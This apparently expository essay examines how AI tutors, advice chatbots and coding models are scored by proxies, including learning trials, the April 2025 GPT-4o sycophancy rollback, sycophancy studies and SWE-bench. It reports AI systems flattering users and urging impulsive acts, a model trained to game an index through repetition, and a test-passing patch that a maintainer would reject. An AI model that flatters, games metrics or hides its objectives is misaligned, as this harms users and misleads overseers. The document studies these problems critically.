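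Some of the poor scores also reflect the instructions the models received. GPT-4o's teaching score rose from 50% to 82% when it was given a longer prompt listing the desired behaviour. The other models in the table gained much less or nothing.

These models are old, but Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a newer benchmark. In *From Solver to Tutor*, they scored whole conversations against six teaching principles, and leading models were still better at tasks with checkable answers than at applying the principles. Training on examples of good teaching raised models' scores substantially, but higher scores don't necessarily mean that pupils would learn more from those models.

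A score for teaching moves also leaves out part of good teaching. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) analysed 2,444 replies to pupils' mistakes. Human annotators had marked each reply on whether it identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and told the pupil what to do next. The paper added up the four marks, and the larger models' totals came close to those of expert tutors. But the models were less likely than the experts to press pupils to explain their reasoning, and their replies were longer and more polite.

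### Few studies follow the student

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of conversational AI tutors from 2022 to August 2026. Of these, 87.5% evaluated some aspect of teaching beyond correct answers, but only 38.6% reported any later outcome for the learner or on the task.

The audit also looked for studies that covered every step from the learner's state to an outcome. To qualify, a study had to estimate something about the learner, such as what she already knew, and use the estimate to choose the tutor's next action. It also had to follow an explicit teaching strategy and report what happened afterwards. Nine studies, or 10.2%, did all of this. A study can fall short at any step. Its tutor might correctly infer that a pupil confuses area with perimeter but then give her the same hint as everyone else.

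Adak and colleagues also sorted the studies by the strongest evidence each one offered about learners.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Quality of single replies or components | 12 |
| Quality of the teaching | 49 |
| What happened later in the task or conversation | 17 |
| Learning gains in real students | 9 |
| Transfer to new material, or retention after a delay | 1 |

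Some of the studies simulated pupils or checked automatic judges and did not need a trial, so these percentages are not failure rates. A fairer comparison uses the 62 studies with an explicit teaching strategy, of which ten measured human learning. Adak and colleagues found their studies by searching selected venues and following citations, so the percentages describe that collection and not all research on AI tutors.

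Most of the studies in the audit assessed the tutor and not the student, which is good evidence that student learning often goes unmeasured. The audit doesn't show that researchers now equate good teaching moves with learning. They may leave learning out because trials are slow and expensive. Macina and colleagues state that their benchmark should help people choose which models to study, not replace studies of learning outcomes. They also warn that developers who train models on their scoring system could end up with worse tutors.

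### An index of adapting to the learner

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, tested that danger with their own score, the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index. They built it to measure whether a tutor adapts to the person it is teaching.

Each test case is a short story about an invented learner, who might be a beginner studying alone. The model plans five activities for this person and makes the same five decisions about each:

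- how advanced the content should be
- what kind of mental task to set, such as repeated practice or connecting ideas
- how much support to give
- how the learner should take part, from listening to working with others
- which approach to the subject to use, such as following a procedure or investigating evidence

Every decision has four options, so a plan consists of 25 choices. Scoring tables based on theories of learning give each choice a value between −1 and +1, depending on the learner. Directive guidance might score well for a beginner and badly for someone more advanced. If *s*₁ is the average value of the five choices in the first activity, *s*₂ the average for the second, and so on, then

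index = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅) ÷ 5

In the tables, the learner has the same knowledge and is at the same stage in the fifth activity as in the first. The paper's title refers to this assumption.

### Why the highest-scoring plan repeats itself

An example with invented numbers, limited to the decision about support, shows the effect of such an average. For a beginner, a demonstration scores 0.8, hints score 0.5 and working alone scores −0.2.

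A teacher might demonstrate twice, give hints twice and then let the learner work alone. That plan scores (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 5 = 0.48. Replacing the last activity with another demonstration raises the score to 0.68. Replacing both sets of hints as well makes the plan five demonstrations in a row and raises the score to 0.80.

The same thing happens with any numbers. Let *m* be the value of the best option. No activity can score more than *m*, so the average of the five can't either. A plan that repeats the best option five times scores exactly *m*. If every other option is worth less, this is the only plan that gets the top score, because including any other option lowers the average. The index adds up its five decisions separately, so the argument applies to each of them.

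More accurate tables wouldn't help. They might change which option gets repeated, but repetition would still win unless two options tied for best.

The proof fails if the learner can change. Suppose that after two demonstrations the beginner has learned something, so a third demonstration is worth only 0.1 and hints are worth 0.7. Five demonstrations would score (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.38, while two demonstrations followed by three rounds of hints would score 0.74.

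### Training a tutor on the index

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro plan lessons for 2,000 invented learners, and its average score was +0.29. They couldn't retrain Gemini because Google doesn't release its weights, so they used an open model, Qwen3-32B, as a proxy. They wrote target plans for 589 cases, mostly of the kinds Gemini had handled worst, using the highest-scoring option for every decision, and trained Qwen to produce such plans.

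Thirty-one people with education degrees rated plans from 1 to 5 without knowing the index or the purpose of the study. They first rated Gemini's plans for the 30 learners on whom it had scored lowest, and several weeks later rated the trained model's plans for the same learners. Both rounds also included eight of Gemini's highest-scoring plans, unchanged.

| Plans | Index, first round | Index, second round | Educators' rating, first round | Educators' rating, second round |
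|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 corrected cases | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 unchanged cases | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The trained model repeated the same choices across all five activities in every plan, including those for 200 learners who weren't in its training data. It copied this repetition from the target plans rather than discovering a loophole. But those targets had the highest possible scores on the index, so the outcome shows what a developer who trusted the index would get.

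The trained model also stopped adapting one decision, the type of mental task, to the learner. It assigned repeated practice to all 200 new learners, whatever they already knew, and the score for that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04. The overall index still rose from 0.30 to 0.42 because gains on the other four decisions outweighed the loss.

The researchers also trained versions of the model on more varied plans, each of which corrected only one decision and left the others unchanged. The best version raised the score on the training cases from 0.185 to 0.25, while the repetitive model reached 0.40. Most of the repetitive model's improvement therefore came from repetition.

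#### What else could explain the lower ratings

The unchanged plans show that the educators hadn't become harsher between rounds. The switch from Gemini to Qwen is harder to rule out as a cause. Before training, Qwen's plans for the 30 learners scored almost the same on the index as Gemini's (0.059 and 0.051) and were about as varied, but no educator rated those Qwen plans. The similar scores are weak evidence that educators would have rated the two models' plans alike, because in the first round the index had no clear relation to the educators' ratings. They gave Gemini's lowest-scoring plans 4.46 and its highest-scoring plans 4.39.

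That lack of agreement also weakens the paper's main conclusion, that a valid measure can be unsafe to train on. The proof supports this for any score built in the same way, but the experiment supports it less well because nobody had shown that the index matched expert judgement. The ratings may have been too uniformly high to reveal a match, since 90% were a 4 or a 5.

The wording of the plans also changed. Gemini had explained each choice by referring to the learner, but the trained model used stock phrases from its training data. When describing the weakest part of a corrected plan, the educators complained of repetition in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, and they rated those plans 2.2 on average. The other corrected plans averaged 3.2, still far below 4.46. The generic wording may well account for much of that remaining drop.

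Some of the index's scores also depended on the learner's progress, but the stories gave the model little information about it, and neither Gemini nor Qwen could reliably work it out. These scores included the one for the decision about mental tasks, where the trained model stopped adapting.

#### Letting the learner progress

The researchers then rescored the plans as if the learner were improving, moving up a stage every two activities and gaining the relevant knowledge by the third. The trained model's lead over the original plans shrank from 0.37 to 0.07. With faster or slower progress, the difference ranged from −0.02 to +0.15, so the original plans were never clearly ahead.

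Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a changing learner removes the reward for pure repetition but still doesn't capture what the educators disliked. That seems right for these plans, but the researchers only rescored existing ones. A model trained on the revised index might have produced better plans.

The raters were graduate students, not serving teachers, and they judged the plans on paper. No pupil followed any of the plans, so the experiment measured trained people's opinions of the teaching, not how much anyone would have learned from it.

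### Testing students without the tutor

Even studies with real students can differ in whether they measure how well a student does while the AI is helping, on a test taken soon afterwards without it, or on a test weeks later.

Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with secondary-school maths students in Turkey, published in 2025. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who practised with plain GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report that students who used a version with tutoring instructions did almost exactly as well on the exam as those without AI. The instructions appear to have prevented the harm, but they didn't improve exam results. A school that looked only at practice scores would have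 chosen plain GPT-4 over no AI.

Other trials have found gains on unaided tests. Contractor and Reyes describe one in which unrestricted AI tutoring raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations. Restricted access raised them by 0.13, a gain that could be due to chance. This result complicates the lesson many people drew from the Turkish trial, that AI helps students learn only if its help is limited.

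*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI tutor called Medly with British students preparing for GCSE science exams. Those assigned to Medly scored 13.95 marks on the final test, compared with 11.39 for those who revised as usual. However, 31% of the students who took the first test didn't take the final one, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group. The comparison would be biased if weaker students were more likely to leave one group than the other.

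*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and the maths platform Eedi, 2025) reports a smaller trial with 165 pupils at five British schools. The trial measured whether learning carried over to new material, which is a more demanding test than a repeat of the same kind of question. Pupils helped by LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors.

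A randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American university found the opposite. Access to a course's AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, and students engaged much less with their courses' online learning systems (discussed in Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*). The trial's researchers suggest that the tutor may have replaced other useful activities. Final grades can also include coursework and participation, so they measure learning less cleanly than an exam does.

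These trials also compared AI with different alternatives: Medly with ordinary revision, LearnLM with human tutors, and the university's tutor with whatever students would otherwise have done in the course. A tutor could do well in one comparison and badly in another without teaching any differently.

Reviews of the evidence are also mixed. In the November 2026 edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, the Stanford AI Hub for Education found 52 studies that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. They came from a collection of 1,686 papers, according to Schwartz's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools. In the March edition, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI improves students' work while they have access to it but has mixed effects once they work alone. The economist David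 Deming read more than 75 studies, most of them randomised trials, for *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026) and came away with some optimism.

Combining results into one average doesn't settle the matter. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 papers that pooled earlier studies of AI in education. All of them reached a positive conclusion, but the audit found serious flaws in the research.

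Evidence about lasting learning is even scarcer. Most of the trials that Contractor and Reyes list used only an unaided exam, but a 2023 study of 69 people learning to program added another test a week later. A week is a short gap in school learning, since pupils may not need fractions again until the following term.

### An hour of tutoring for the GRE

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around students' test results. Their company, Handshake AI, funded the study and recruited 2,383 people through its platform. Each took half of a practice GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, then spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. They then took a second test without help. The learning gain is the second score minus the first.

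Students with an AI tutor gained 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. Students with a human tutor gained 7.0 points more than the video group. After further adjustments, the researchers estimated that students with AI tutors gained 0.6 points less than those with human tutors, with a plausible range from 2.2 points less to 1.0 point more. They had decided to treat any difference within about 4.1 points as equivalent, so the result met their standard for equivalence.

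The result is encouraging, but it rests on only 140 sessions with human tutors, and one of the researchers' checks failed to establish equivalence. No group practised alone, so the study can't separate the benefit of having a tutor from the benefit of working through problems.

Northcutt and colleagues also divide the cost of a session by the learning gain to get a price in dollars per percentage point. By this measure, Google's Gemma 4 31B was 918 times cheaper than a human tutor. This is a form of commensuration, because it treats a point gained with Gemma as equal to a point gained with a person. Gemma passed the equivalence test, but it could plausibly have been as much as 3.9 points worse than the human tutors, which is more than half of the human tutors' advantage over the videos.

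#### Expert opinion and student gains

The study also allows a rare comparison between teaching moves and learning. Fifty-one expert tutors compared the lesson plans and practice problems the models wrote, and their preferences clearly separated most of the models. But students' average gains under the 12 AI tutors ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points, and those differences could easily be chance (p = 0.755).

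A better lesson plan may make little difference in one hour of exam preparation, or the study may have been too small to detect real differences. Each tutor had only about 160 sessions, and the margin of error on each average was around 2.4 points. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that fast replies made up for weaker plans. In the maths sessions, students who got faster replies sent more messages, and those who sent more messages solved more practice problems correctly. But across the 12 tutors, faster models didn't produce larger gains.

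#### What the tutors' instructions asked for

The instructions gave each AI tutor the ultimate goal of maximising the student's score on the second test, and added "ideally you help them genuinely learn too". They also barred it from telling students that the goal was to maximise the score regardless of learning. Taken alone, this wording puts the tutors in a position like that of the Texarkana contractors, whose job was to raise scores.

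The rest of the design makes that reading less convincing. The tutors never saw the second test and were repeatedly instructed to teach methods that students could use elsewhere. The wording is clear evidence of optimisation, but Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only immediate gains, and they don't seem to have mistaken an hour's gain for lasting learning.

The study left out a later test partly because of cost and partly because AI models change so fast that a long study could be out of date before it was published. Any benchmark-maker who wants to keep up with new models will face the same pressure, and the easiest response is to measure what students can do an hour after tutoring.

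### How Khan Academy tunes its tutor

A developer that changes its tutor every few weeks has even less time to wait. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free lessons and exercises, runs an AI tutor called Khanmigo. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Khan Academy's staff decide whether a change has improved Khanmigo.

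For practice exercises, Khan Academy staff mainly measure whether a pupil who has used Khanmigo gets the next question right without it. For problems that pupils bring from elsewhere, the main measure is cognitive engagement. An LLM judge decides whether the pupil is explaining and reasoning or only asking for the answer. The staff also track how often Khanmigo gives the answer away, but as a secondary measure.

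Khan Academy tries each change to Khanmigo on some of its pupils for a week or two and keeps it if the measures improve. More than 40 such experiments in five months helped raise pupils' success on the next question by 10% and engagement by 14%. Khan Academy used to tune Khanmigo on collections of single replies. Those tests couldn't include what the pupil did next, and Khanmigo soon scored so well on them that further improvements were hard to detect.

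One experiment shows why a good teaching move, such as withholding answers, is an unreliable goal. Staff cut back the guidance that a separate maths-checking component passed to the tutor, Khanmigo. It then gave away 85% fewer answers, but cognitive engagement fell by 18%. Udeshi and colleagues think that pupils who didn't get the answer kept asking for it. Pupils also find new ways to get answers from Khanmigo after each change, so part of the improvement usually disappears. In another experiment, the tutor reviewed earlier skills and showed a worked example before returning to the question. Success on the next question rose by 2.7%, with a margin of error almost as large.

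Success on the next question is a closer measure of learning than a judge's opinion of a reply, but it can also mislead. It counts only questions that pupils attempt without further help. Suppose 100 pupils attempt the next question and 60 get it right. If a new version of the tutor leads 20 of the other 40 to ask for help again, those 20 are no longer counted, and the success rate rises from 60% to 75% although nobody has learned more. The success rate also depends on who uses the system. It rose over Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because pupils who practise on holiday are more motivated.

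Pupils who hardly use the tutor have little effect on either measure, but a school that paid for access would care about them too. Adak and colleagues cite a study in which long-term access to Khanmigo didn't automatically lead to much real tutoring.

Khan Academy openly optimises for these measures, but Udeshi and colleagues call them leading indicators and still expect learning to show up in standardised tests, which is a reason to doubt that the measures have redefined tutoring for them. Their choice also binds only their own staff. If an education ministry approved AI tutors according to how rarely they give away answers, it would write one teaching move into the rules for every school. Khanmigo improved greatly on that measure while its pupils became less engaged.

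## Personal advice judged by what users like

Nobody can mark a chatbot's answer to "Should I take the job?" the way Khan Academy marks a pupil's next answer. Sensible people would also disagree about what belongs on a checklist for such answers, like the ones physicians write for health advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates that people ask for personal guidance in about 6% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and that three-quarters of these conversations are about health, careers, relationships or money.

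Developers have mostly scored personal advice by whether users like it. They count clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, ask people to choose between two replies, and track how often people come back.

### How a click changes a chatbot

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is thinking of cutting off her sister, who wants another loan. The chatbot could say she is right to protect herself, or it could ask what happened to the earlier loans and suggest talking to her sister first.

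If she clicks thumbs-up, the developer can add her click to millions of others and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The developer then trains the chatbot to raise the reward model's scores, much as researchers trained medical models to raise their checklist scores. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) did this with the "love" reactions that people left on a chatbot's messages. The researchers trained a moderate version and an aggressive version, which gave more weight to predicted love reactions, and randomly assigned real users to one of these or the original. Users left more love reactions as the weight increased. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and the aggressive version also began ending conversations unprompted, perhaps because people tend to leave a love reaction when they say goodbye.

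A choice between two replies gives the reward model a comparison to learn from. Developers commonly fit its scores, *r*, so that

probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If 60% of people prefer the reassuring reply about the sister, it scores about 0.4 points higher than the other reply. Unless the model can distinguish the two groups of users, training then pushes the chatbot towards reassurance for everyone, including the 40% who preferred the other reply.

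Return visits matter more when a developer decides whether to release a new version. The developer first tries the version on a small share of users in an A/B test, much as Khan Academy does.

All of these signals come from the person who asked, and most come within minutes. The sister can't rate the reply. If the woman had promised her sister the money, she might give a reply a thumbs-down because it pointed this out. The developer will have used the ratings long before it becomes clear whether the two are still speaking at Christmas. Return visits can even be misleading, since a person whose quarrel has got worse has more reason to come back than one who has settled it.

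### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave user ratings more influence in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The fuller of its two public explanations, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes training that combines several reward signals. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

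The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

An invented example shows how changing the weights can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a man wants to quit his job tomorrow without a plan. The main signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and an agreeable one at 0.6, while predicted thumbs-up scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and predicted thumbs-up has 20%, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the agreeable reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the scores from each signal are the same.

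Before the release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. A/B tests suggested that users liked it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said this one felt slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the good results against the unease of a few staff, and released the update because users had responded well.

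The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, citing four employees, reports that the version known internally as HH did best in the A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily. According to OpenAI, its testers worried about tone and style but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If that is right, OpenAI overruled a more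 specific warning than the one it described.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's shorter, earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In it, the company promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. In the second account, OpenAI changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability can block a release, and it committed to acting on testers' judgement even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an early trial for volunteers.

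This is good evidence of omission, since the launch tests did not cover sycophancy, and of optimisation, since the ratings became part of the reward. OpenAI's diagnosis of the cause is less certain, because OpenAI called it an early assessment, several things had changed at once, and neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

The evidence for redefinition is mixed. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI's written standard for a good reply never changed. But when the company judged this model, it let users' approval decide, which fits Nguyen's idea of application capture. One decision doesn't establish a habit, though, and trusting many users over a few uneasy testers is not obviously foolish. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have misgivings about a model that turns out to be fine, so it is hard to know how many good updates the new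 rule would stop.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI says it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It still tracks an older measure, whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. According to press accounts, HH had done well on daily returns.

### Liking advice and being better off for it

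Users' long-term satisfaction with advice is different from whether it benefited them. The woman with the sister might like a reply when she reads it (approval at the time), and six months later, knowing how things turned out, she might be glad or sorry that she followed it (approval on reflection). She could still be wrong about whether she and her sister are better off (benefit), since she will never see what would have happened if she had done something else.

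Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared approval at the time with what advice did to people's intentions. They began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. An LLM judge sorted the replies, and for most of the material the researchers calculated

endorsement rate = replies that explicitly approve ÷ (replies that explicitly approve + replies that explicitly disapprove)

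On average the models approved 49% more often than people did. The formula ignores replies that take no clear side, which were the majority, so a typical model's rate is based on about 885 of the 3,027 general requests for advice. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The human figure for these posts is 0% only because the researchers chose posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

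Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects on people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table gives the effect of approval, compared with disapproval, on seven-point scales.

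| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own dispute, live chat (800) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. Asking them about objectivity or fairness might not have helped, because they often described the approving model as objective or honest. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence on them.

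However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery. Cheng and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that they instructed the other chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from people giving in to a scolding. Nobody knew who was right in the real disputes, either, so some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

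*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison, a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a preregistered study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but the result suggests that disapproval accounts for part of the effect they found.

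Repeated conversations with a flattering chatbot did lower people's satisfaction with their real social lives. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. At the end, the flattered group rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as before. The difference is small, and the researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, for which flattery should matter most.

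### After the conversation

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute studied what people did with advice. They recruited 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. In these conversations, the model had one of eight sets of instructions, which varied the safety guidance, how practical the advice was and how much the model knew about the person. A control group chatted about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

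Among people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also picked up some suggestions. People followed more than 60% of even the high-stakes advice. The researchers combined several questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no clear difference.

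People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't. But this was equally true in the hobby group, so the content of the personal advice may have had little to do with it. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to change their lives. The researchers also asked participants, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" This comes close to asking whether users approve of the advice on reflection, and the answers didn't differ between the personal advice and hobby groups.

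These results don't show that the advice was useless. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have felt without one, and a general well-being score may not reflect the value of one sensible decision about a pension. Good advice can also make people feel worse for a while, for instance by persuading them to leave a bad job. The trial collected no data on the colleagues and partners involved in these problems. It also used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, almost a year before the sycophantic update.

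A longer trial suggests that users' initial approval fades. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered an open model's internal activity so that it acted more or less as if it wanted a relationship with the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday, about either personal matters or politics. They rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, and at no point rated them more helpful.

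Their attachment still grew. Each week people felt sadder about the conversations ending, more so with the friendlier versions, although four weeks of use brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health. A developer looking at return visits could easily mistake this attachment for usefulness. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will like friendly behaviour later.

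### Measuring sycophancy

By 2026 developers were measuring sycophancy directly. Anthropic had a Claude model read roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance. The model checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

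Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which the user pushes back. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. Anthropic tested the next models by having them continue from the openings of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that much else had changed between the two models, so it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data.

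The measure gives credit for unwelcome truths, which a thumbs-up leaves out, but it could reward too much firmness. If the woman replies that her sister has gambled away every loan so far, a good adviser may well change its advice. If the grader can't distinguish this from caving in, a model trained hard on its scores could become stubborn. The grader, like Claude, also has only one side's account of the quarrel.

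Financial advice is easier to score by its results. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study that simulated the finances of people who receive AI advice. Most simulated users over 30 built meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million, whereas around 40% of the real people who wrote the questions had less than $10,000. The simulation can't show that those people would have followed the advice, and lifetime savings would be an odd measure for someone who wants to retire early or support a parent.

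In other areas, researchers may not agree on which result is good. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) discusses a trial in which people reflected on their careers for four days, either with a GPT-4o agent or in a written journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. Whether that helped or harmed someone would depend on how well they had chosen.

### Users as judges

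That disagreement is a good reason to leave the judgement to users. They know their own circumstances and live with the consequences. A company that overrides their preferences for their own good claims to know better than they do how they should live. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that users rebelled, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. Fortune estimated that around 100,000 people still used the old model every day.

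Users may have valued more than flattery. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts who compared advice from several sources rated GPT-4o above GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. People also don't accept everything a chatbot tells them. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), few people adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. Kirk and colleagues found that people liked moderately friendly models better than extremely friendly ones.

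Even when users are the right judges, a thumbs-up can be a bad way to collect their judgments. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Participants could distinguish feeling understood from getting useful advice when asked about them, but a single click records only an overall preference.

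The woman is entitled to choose a chatbot that takes her side, but if her rating is used in training, it also affects the advice given to other people, who may want a frank opinion. Letting each user choose a personality, as OpenAI proposed, addresses this problem better than training one model on everyone's ratings. However, it doesn't help the sister, who has a stake in the advice but no say in it.

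Respecting users' judgement is therefore a reason to ask them more specific questions later, such as whether they would take the same advice again, knowing how it turned out. Anthropic can't learn this from its transcripts, which don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or who users would otherwise have asked, so it proposes to interview people after they have received guidance.

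## Software repair judged by passing tests

A programmer who repairs a fault can run the program and see whether the fault is gone, whereas it can take months to find out whether personal advice was good. Software repair therefore suits benchmarks well, though the tests still leave out part of what programmers want from a repair.

### From a reported fault to a task

Much open-source software is kept on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a fault (an "issue") or propose a change to the code (a "pull request"). A project's maintainers review each pull request and either merge it into the project or send it back. *SWE-bench* (2023) is a benchmark of 2,294 tasks drawn from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each task pairs an issue with the pull request that fixed it.

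The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that a maintainer would see the same things. The model then writes a patch, or set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests that will be used to grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. Others passed before and should still pass; these check whether the patch has broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, whereas HealthBench gives partial credit.

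OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, selected after three engineers checked each of 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

A patch that passes the tests makes the program behave correctly in the cases tested, which is much stronger evidence than a judge's opinion of how the code looks. It may still fail in other cases or be too badly written to maintain. A correct patch can also fail the tests, because they may check for behavior that the issue didn't mention.

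### A patch that a maintainer would send back

One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django compared each new username with a pattern of allowed characters but accepted names that ended in an invisible line break. The pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches both the end of the text and the position just before a final line break. The human programmer replaced the dollar sign with a stricter symbol in both places where the pattern appeared.

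Suppose a model leaves both patterns alone and pastes the same six lines of code into both places to reject any username that contains a line break. The hidden tests submit a username ending in a line break and get the required error. Ordinary usernames still work, so the patch passes.

A maintainer would probably send the patch back, because it leaves the faulty pattern in place for someone to reuse elsewhere and adds two copies of the new check that must be kept consistent. People signing up to the website would notice nothing wrong, but the code would be harder to maintain, which tests run today can't detect.

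### What maintainers would merge

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human review. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them (±19 points). METR staff read a sample of its patches and found none that a project could merge unchanged. Working code often had too few tests of its own, incorrect formatting or poor general quality.

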